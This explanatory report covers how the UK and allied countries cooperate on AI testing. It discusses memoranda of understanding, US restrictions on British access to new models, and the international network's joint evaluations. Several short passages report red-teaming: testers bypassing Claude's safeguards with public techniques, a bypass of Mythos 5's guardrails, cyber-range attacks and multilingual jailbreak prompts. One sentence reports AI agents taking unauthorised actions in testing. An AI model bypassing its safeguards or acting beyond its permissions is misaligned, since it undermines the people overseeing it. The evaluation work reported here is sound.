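# How small and allied countries cooperate on AI safety and security, with each other and with the United Kingdom

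## Why countries without frontier AI companies cooperate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, most of them American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) or Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba). People and governments elsewhere pay to use the models over the internet, or download them if the developer publishes the files. Five American operators of very large data centres also control about 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, according to a Reuters report published by ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

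A criminal in one country can use an AI model from a second to attack a hospital in a third, so countries without frontier AI companies still face the risks. The British government counts help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the serious risks, as UKAuthority reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Keeping the strongest models closed, so that they run only on their makers' servers, does not help for long, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, follow within months. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government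 with no influence over any developer therefore has perhaps half a year, at least in cyber security, before a new capability in a closed model becomes freely available.

### What it takes to judge a model

To use that time, a government has to find out what a new model can do. Developers publish their own test results, but they have an interest in the outcome. An independent evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves) requires access to the model, computing power, specialists, secure facilities and test sets.

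Testers first need access to the model. An ordinary customer account is enough to test a released model as the public uses it. To find dangers before release, testers need pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before it is released. Ideally, they also get a version without the filters that block dangerous requests, because a filter can hide an ability that a determined attacker would later reach. Testers also need computing power because they repeat each task many times, and an AI agent, a system that plans steps and uses tools, may work on a single task for hours.

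The specialists include engineers skilled in capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a test shows what a model can really do. Others know enough virology or network intrusion to recognise a dangerous answer. Some of the work requires secure facilities, because unreleased models are targets for theft and a detailed test on weapons contains information that could be misused. Test sets, the collections of tasks and correct answers, have to stay at least partly secret, since a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability.

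A small country can rent computing power and build a secure room, but it will usually find it much harder to get access to unreleased models and to hire specialists. A developer gains little from giving an unreleased model to one more government with a small market, and developers want to hire the same specialists. Test sets, methods and findings take a lot of work to produce but almost none to copy, so this knowledge about testing is the natural thing for governments to share. They can't share access to models as freely, because the developer grants it and can refuse it.

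Britain is in an intermediate position. It has a strong testing body but, as The Indian Express noted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, no major AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American group. UK AISI has access to models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. In September 2026, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that tests of the latest generation were under way, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

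### AI safety institutes and the British example

An AI safety institute is a publicly backed body that studies and tests advanced AI; names differ by country. UK AISI tests models before and after release, looks for ways around their safeguards, develops protective measures and advises ministers. It is not a regulator and has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They still judge it highly effective, and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests and drawing top technical staff into government for less than the private sector pays. The vulnerability figure comes from the annual report of the ministry that then ran the institute, so the government is reporting on its own work.

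The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to mark a focus on risks with security implications. At the time, critics saw signs that ministers were losing interest in safety more broadly.

UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until 22 July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up the department and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. Narayan attends cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*.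 In October 2026 the institute's website still described it to search engines as a DSIT directorate.

A country that is still setting up an AI institute cooperates at first largely to learn how to do the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with organisations similar to UK AISI, including France and Japan, often set up with British help. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute that will supply technical expertise and support strategic risk assessment, according to the research organisation LawAI, which names UK AISI as one of the models for it. Australia was still establishing its institute when it signed a partnership with the British one in May 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

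Britain has both resources to offer such partners and a motive for working with them. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, called UK AISI the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating powerful models. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, presented work with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada as a way to shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. (A middle power is a state with influence but without the weight of those two.) She said many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI after it tested Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved able to exploit security weaknesses.

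### What a memorandum of understanding commits a government to

Most of this cooperation is based on memoranda of understanding (MoUs) or joint statements with the same legal status. An MoU records what governments or agencies intend to do together and, in British practice, is not legally binding.

Before the British government can ratify a treaty, it must lay the text before both Houses of Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by voting against it repeatedly. This procedure does not apply to a memorandum of understanding (MoU). The UK Parliament's guide *Scrutiny of international agreements* explains that ministers need not even tell Parliament that an MoU exists, although it can contain significant commitments, including financial ones.

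The House of Lords International Agreements Committee set out the drawbacks of memorandums of understanding (MoUs) in *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Rwanda* (2022), a report on a plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. That MoU took effect on signature, and neither government could enforce it. The committee thought this unacceptable because the rights of individuals depended on the text. The objection has less force for AI testing. Foreign Office guidance quoted in the report recommends MoUs for technical matters, for details that change often, and for defence or technology matters where documents need to be classified. Exchanging test methods and security findings fits that description well.

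Another of the committee's complaints does apply to AI. The government has no central register of MoUs and publishes their texts at its own discretion, so outsiders often have only a press release to rely on.

These documents avoid the wording of treaties. A table for drafters by the treaty lawyer Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, pairs treaty terms with their non-binding equivalents: "will" for "shall", "participants" for "parties", "come into effect" for "enter into force". British drafters also avoid the title "agreement". Press officers are less careful, and the UK government's press release *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* calls an MoU an "agreement". Hill warns that some states also use the name MoU for binding instruments, so the title alone does not show whether a document is binding. Australia follows the British usage,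 and its foreign ministry's *Australia's practice concluding less than treaty status instruments* (DFAT) describes an MoU as a political commitment without legal rights or obligations.

The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), signed in November 2026, is typical. It sets out intentions, disclaims any rights or obligations under international or domestic law, and makes all cooperation subject to "available resources". It includes no funding figure, and neither do the British announcements of the arrangements with Australia and Canada.

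A partner that receives nothing under a memorandum of understanding (MoU) cannot take the matter to court. It can only complain or stop contributing. The arrangement lasts as long as both sides find it useful, so a signature or press release is weak evidence that any joint work has taken place. However, ministers can conclude an MoU at a single meeting and revise it as the technology changes, both of which would take longer with a treaty.

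### Six forms of cooperation

Governments without frontier developers have combined their efforts in six main ways.

- A bilateral agreement between institutes sets out what two national testing bodies intend to exchange, usually findings and methods and sometimes staff. The MoU between Britain and Australia is an example.
- In a network for joint testing, institutes from several countries run the same tests on the same models and compare results, which helps to show when a score depends on the tester's method. The main one is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which until December 2025 bore the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
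- A pooled research fund collects money or computing time from several governments, companies or charities and awards it to researchers working on a common set of problems. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI leads, is such a fund.
- A security-agency channel links cyber security or intelligence services, which can pass on sensitive reports that a research institute could not publish. Britain and Canada plan to use the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States, for sensitive reporting on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).
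- In an exchange of complementary assets, each country offers something that the other lacks, such as energy, data or testing expertise. Ukraine and Britain intend to combine Ukrainian battlefield experience with British technology, industry and research, as their leaders declared in the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*.
- A political coalition is a group of governments that take a common position towards the developers and the larger powers. Canada's Prime Minister, Mark Carney, joined one when he signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched at the United Nations in September 2026.

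One arrangement can combine several of these forms. The Norwegian statement, for example, covers computing infrastructure, defence and contact between testing bodies, and involves both countries' cyber security agencies.

### The United Kingdom's arrangements with other countries

Britain concluded its early arrangements in 2024. The American and British technology ministers signed a memorandum of understanding in Washington, as BTW Media reported in *U.S. and UK announce partnership on science of AI safety*. UK AISI formed a partnership with Inria, France's national research institute for digital science, according to the news site DIGIT. Ministers announced £800,000 at the same time, but this was for joint research bids under programmes such as Horizon Europe, not for the partnership. Singapore and the UK agreed a Memorandum of Cooperation in November, described in the Singaporean Ministry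 of Digital Development and Information's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024).

The American arrangement went further than most on access to models. In the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the two institutes promised to test models jointly and share access to them. The British announcements of the 2026 arrangements with Australia, Canada and Norway include promises to exchange information and good practice, but no promise to share access to models.

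The UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* covers technology broadly and includes a promise of closer work between the two countries' institutes. The AI Security Institute's *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security* covers only AI. The joint statement complements Germany's plans for its own institute, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. In a statement reproduced by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, the German minister, Karsten Wildberger, stressed that the cooperation respects the powers of the European Union's AI Office.

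Two of the arrangements concern military AI rather than the testing of commercial models. One is the Ukrainian declaration, though it does include joint work on checking that systems are reliable. The other is the UK's defence partnership with the United States, which The Business Times reported in *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*.

There is no official list to check these cases against. A minister told Parliament in May 2026 that any British department may negotiate an MoU and that the Foreign Office keeps no central record (Parallel Parliament, *Treaties*, 2026). Britain may therefore have arrangements with South Korea and India, even though they are not in the table below. For Japan and Germany, the table gives the month by which the text was public.

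| Partner | Date | Form | Signing or issuing bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2024 | MoU between institutes | US Commerce Secretary; UK Technology Secretary |
| France | 2024 | Partnership between institutes | Inria; UK AISI |
| Canada | May 2024, renewed 13 October 2026 | Partnership between institutes | The two governments |
| Singapore | 6 November 2024 | Memorandum of Cooperation | Ministry of Digital Development and Information; DSIT |
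| Australia | 25 May 2026 | MoU between institutes | Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy; UK AI minister |
| Japan | By June 2026 | Technology partnership with a passage on the two institutes | The two governments |
| Germany | By July 2026 | Joint statement | Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation; DSIT |
| Ukraine | 24 August 2026 (publication) | Joint declaration of intent on defence AI | President of Ukraine; UK Prime Minister |
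| United States (defence) | 22 September 2026 (announcement) | Defence AI partnership | Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office; UK Defence Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce |
| Norway | 12 November 2026 | Joint statement of intent | Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance; UK AI minister |

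## The United Kingdom and the United States: joint testing and restricted access

UK AISI can tell its partners only what it has found out itself, and it needs the consent of American companies to study the strongest models before release. In 2026 it became clear that the American government also had to tolerate this work. The British and American institutes had set out to test models together in 2024.

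### The 2024 memorandum and the first joint tests

The two governments signed their memorandum on 1 April 2024, five months after announcing their institutes. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), an official summary, says the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes, and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also planned to do technical research together, look into exchanging staff and share information across all their activities. The joint test is the easiest item for an outsider to check because it was the only one with a numerical target.

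The two governments had to respect national laws and contracts when sharing information. A developer that gives UK AISI access to an unreleased model can set contractual conditions on what the institute passes on, even to a close ally. The governments also planned similar partnerships with other countries and joint work on international testing standards. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, expected the partnership to produce better evaluations and more rigorous guidance, according to Computer Weekly's *US and UK agree AI safety collaboration*.

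The institutes soon went beyond the promised test on a public model and tested two models before release. They published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. The tests covered biology, cyber security, and software and AI development. For Claude, the institutes also examined the built-in safeguards, which the American testers bypassed in most cases with techniques that were already public. Of 40 public cyber security exercises, o1 solved 45 per cent, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had little time for testing. Developers have long since replaced both models, so the results matter mainly as proof that two governments could examine the same unreleased model and publish their findings within weeks of its release.

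The Trump administration has since renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI announced more agreements with developers, which allow it to evaluate models before release and study them afterwards, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put CAISI's funding for the year at about $10 million and the British government's backing for UK AISI at £360 million, though the two sums may cover different periods. The United States thus had its own early access to new models, but Britain had more people and money to examine them.

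### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 UK AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The Star reported that no other government body outside the United States received the model for safety testing.

The best-known result came from a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an AI agent tries to carry out a complete attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* later noted that the simulated network was small and weakly defended. The result therefore gave little indication of how the model would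 fare against an organisation with good defences and staff watching for intruders.

The evaluation nevertheless gave Britain something to offer other countries. In late April, Kendall described their interest and said Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' next meeting in July, ARY News reported. She added that this work should not be seen as weakening the relationship with the United States. Her account of the interest may be biased, since she was praising an institute in her own department. Australia did sign its MoU less than a month later, but the two sides had probably started talking before the Mythos results came out.

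### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers rather than try to sort them by nationality.

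The government then eased its restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Anthropic said it could release Mythos 5 to a select group of large American companies and agencies. Lutnick lifted the order less than three weeks after issuing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Mythos 5 still did not go on general sale, and Anthropic was still discussing with the government which other organisations could have it.

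A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Other British users still lost the models along with everyone else. Chatham House pointed out that the ban also shut out cyber defenders in allied countries.

Two White House offices asked but did not order OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The report relied on one unnamed person, but OpenAI said in June that it would limit new models to "trusted partners" to comply with government requests.

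In July the argument turned to who chooses those partners. Anthropic gives its strongest cyber models to members of a group called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* recounted a CNBC report in which two unnamed people said the government would now have to approve both lists. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said the companies' participation was voluntary. The two accounts are compatible in practice, because a company that has just had two models blocked for weeks has good reason to treat a voluntary request as an instruction.

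### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The Greek news site enikos.gr reported in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* that Anthropic itself had announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was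 working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. Anthropic did not explain the decision further. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

De Zoete's letter also contains the best evidence that Britain had not lost all access. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. The Cabinet Office made the same point to reporters, as ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted.

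On 24 September Politico reported a more general restriction. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior US official and another person who knew of the request. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The report is credible because officials of both governments gave the same account. But OpenAI declined to comment, Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply, and the British government said only that it continued to work closely with all of them.

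It is less clear which models the request affected. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before Politico's report. ITPro counted Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but it inferred this from Politico's report, and neither company confirmed it.

### Access since October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had restored the UK's access to new AI models after lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". The Indian Express reported that his conversations had made him "very confident" that testing could continue.

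His statement does not settle the matter, because Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not name every model under test, and ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption may have lasted longer, because the institute had already been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September.

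Better evidence about OpenAI came on 1 December in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The testers ran both models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. They used a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error had given the models more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected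 organisation. The testing does show that UK AISI still had a close working relationship with OpenAI.

The table sets out the evidence for each model.

| Model | UK AISI's access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in April 2026 | The institute's published evaluation |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Before release | Minister's statement in the House of Lords, without version numbers |
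| GPT-6 Astra | Before release | De Zoete's letter; Cabinet Office statement |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before release | De Zoete's letter; Anthropic's announcement |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Unclear | Press reports based on unnamed officials |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Under test by 12 October 2026 | Narayan's public statement |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested with safeguards off; timing relative to release unclear | The institute's published evaluation |

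### The American case for restriction

The senior official who spoke to Politico said that the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before partners received the models, "because they're American companies". The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The argument has some force for a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, because defenders need time to fix what it finds and it could leak from any additional organisation that holds it.

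On this reasoning, Britain would still receive models, but later. The institute could test a model before public release if the American agencies had finished first, which may be what happened with GPT-6 Astra. How much the delay matters for Britain depends on how long the American review takes and whether the developer waits for British results before releasing the model.

The June order had a different basis. Lutnick invoked technologies essential to national security, and officials doubted Anthropic's safeguards, citing a method Amazon had found to bypass those of Mythos 5. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three phone calls that the bypass did not free the model from its guardrails, but he failed to persuade the officials.

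A ban on foreigners is poorly suited to addressing this worry, because an American criminal could exploit a weak safeguard just as easily. The government also treated similar models differently. In the same month, OpenAI released an updated cyber model that scored 85.6 per cent on a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, against 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. It also widened its partnerships with organisations in allied countries, including Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, as Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reported. Axios mentioned reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed to the order. If so, a partner can't predict whether it will get access to a model from the model's risks alone.

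Some of Trump's allies opposed the restrictions too. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had criticised Anthropic for keeping its consumer model available despite the safety concern. But he also warned that limiting access to the best American models would undercut the strategy of outcompeting China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Foreign customers who cannot get an American model may well download a Chinese one instead.

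Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects the restrictions to continue because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". TNW suggested that Washington could see a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Burnham may have strengthened that impression by proposing a single set of global principles and standards for AI in the same week as Politico's report. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

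### The British case for access

The British government's standard reply, that the risks "do not stop at national borders", explains why Britain wants access but gives the United States little reason to grant it. The stronger argument is that UK AISI's findings are also useful to Americans. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. In August the institute's testers had caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. A developer or an American agency that excludes UK AISI loses a second check on its own work.

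That argument appeals to American self-interest, and Britain has no legal right to invoke if it fails. Some critics concluded from the Mythos 5.1 episode that governments should make testing mandatory, a demand that later became part of a wider political campaign.

The government has so far chosen to persuade Washington and to spend more at home. It announced a further £120 million for UK AISI on 24 October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and had already committed £1.6 billion to British AI companies and hardware. The extra funding makes the institute a more useful tester, and a domestic industry might one day give Britain something to bargain with, but neither sum buys access to an American model. A House of Commons committee warned that Britain may not be able to count even on its allies for technology, according to the University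 of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*.

### What voluntary access means for a third country

A third country can rely on British findings about an unreleased model only if the developer offers the model to UK AISI, the US government allows this, and the terms of access let the institute pass on what it learns. The third country normally has no say in any of these decisions.

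Partner governments are most likely to be denied access to the models they most need to know about. Mythos 5.1 was available only to approved American organisations, so foreign governments could not test it even through a customer account. Without a British evaluation, they had to rely on the developer's claims and whatever the US government chose to share. The Trump administration has declined to publish its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

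Other institutes felt this dependence in the summer, when delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). Partners may not get much notice from the UK government either. The public learned from a newspaper that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, and ministers never gave a full account of which models were affected. Partners would do well to ask Britain, for each new model, whether UK AISI has it, in what version and under what conditions.

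Getting access directly from the developer is possible but slow. The European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

British help with methods is more dependable than British help with access to models. UK AISI publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, and several other national institutes already use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A country that has learned to use Inspect can test any model it can access, including open-weight ones, whatever the US government decides about the next release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to focus more on such tools and on research, since it can no longer count on privileged access.

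Even full pre-deployment access would leave a gap. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned in a letter to the Prime Minister, published on 30 November, that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. A third country could therefore receive a British evaluation on the day a model goes on sale, months after the company began using it.

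## The international network and its joint tests

The Network mainly helps its members test models they can already access. It links public testing bodies in the European Union and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have published three joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They mostly used open-weight models, and their aim was to compare testing methods rather than rank the models. The most useful findings are about how a test can produce a wrong result.

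### From the Seoul summit to British coordination

The Network grew out of the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a statement affirming the importance of international cooperation, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). Germany and Italy signed it but are not members of the Network, while Kenya joined the Network at its launch without having signed.

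The network launched in San Francisco six months later, with the United States as host and first chair, according to *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), a notice from ANSI, the American national standards body. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the network was first called, set four priorities: research, testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement qualified each priority with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member had to share results it preferred to keep.

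Members met in San Diego in December 2025, agreed on the present name and made the United Kingdom coordinator, according to *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, a report from CADE, a civil society project on digital governance. The Network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done.

The United States remained a member. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, says that NIST's AI institute, CAISI, takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Britain coordinates the work, but the United States has considerable influence on its content. NIST noted that the members'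 preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and the Network later built its guidance on a NIST document. A smaller member that adopts the Network's methods is therefore largely adopting American ones.

### Shared principles and the 2026 guidance

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the network's members published in February 2026. Members agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Test conditions should suit the purpose, such as finding a model's best or ordinary performance. Evaluators should also check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, and report each evaluation separately. Reports should include estimates of uncertainty and headline findings that non-specialists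 can understand. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures.

Few specialists would object to any of this. The five questions that members left open are more revealing:

- Should every evaluation start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money, people and time are short?
- Which information should they share, and which should they withhold?
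- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test a whole AI system, rather than only the model inside it?

Individual members have since published answers to some of them: Singapore on testing systems, Canada on disclosure and France on limited resources.

The Network completed its first guidance document around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. Kendall had announced such guidance in April. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) divides it into four parts. The full text is in *Best Practice* (2026), under the Network's abbreviated name, NAAIMES.

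- Objectives and choice of test: evaluators define what they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They then look for an existing benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method, that measures it. A benchmark is of little use if all strong models score near the top, or if the models saw the questions during training.
- Comparability: evaluators should grade the answers of every model by the same criteria. The prompts may differ, because a prompt that works badly on one model shows little about what that model could do.
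- Capability elicitation: evaluators should work in rounds, and record what they changed, why, and what happened to the score. Too little effort underestimates a model, while fitting the prompts too closely to the test also distorts the result.
- Running the evaluation: evaluators should keep logs of the model version, settings, prompts and scoring method, and go through individual results to find errors.

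Many of these tests use a judge model, an AI model that grades the output of another. NAAIMES asks evaluators to check these grades against human judgement on a representative sample. It leaves open whether versions of a test that need less computing power count as good practice, a question that matters most to the members with the least money.

*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) does not cover AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, the design of new tests or the interpretation of results. A new testing body could use the guidance to run a published set of questions competently. It would still have to learn elsewhere how to run a simulated network like the one on which UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, and how high a score must be before it should concern ministers.

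### November 2024: three institutes test one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, to check whether a model makes up answers. MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages.

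The institutes knew that the first two benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about a strong model, but they wanted to see whether three teams would get the same score from the same model. The three teams got different scores, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' (2024) account of the pilot.

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score (%) | Prompts for SQuAD2.0 |
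|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, Singapore's first score was 6.5 percentage points below the American one, although both teams had given the model the same eight worked examples. The three institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it allowed the model to write. After they corrected for both, the scores were within two points of each other. An institute working alone would have had no particular reason to doubt a score of 89.9 per cent.

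The Americans scored higher on SQuAD2.0 because they had spent more time improving their instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, so debugging would not have closed this gap. (The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.) All three scores are correct, but they describe the same model under different conditions. A government that receives only a score from a partner therefore can't tell whether a low one reflects a weak model or rushed testing.

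Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and far worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers wrote the worked examples in English for all fourteen languages, which may have lowered the scores in the other languages. Members concluded that they needed native speakers, which gave countries with small testing teams something to contribute.

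### February 2025: safeguards in ten languages

In the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, Singapore and Japan led a test of safeguards in ten languages and the United Kingdom led a test of cyber skills. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language test in full. The language test covered Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

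The full set contained 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, either by hand or by machine with checks by native speakers. Singapore ran all the tests on Moonshot, its open-source testing toolkit. A judge model graded the responses, and members then regraded them by hand in the languages they knew. Australia and Japan also repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems to see whether the computing environment changed the results.

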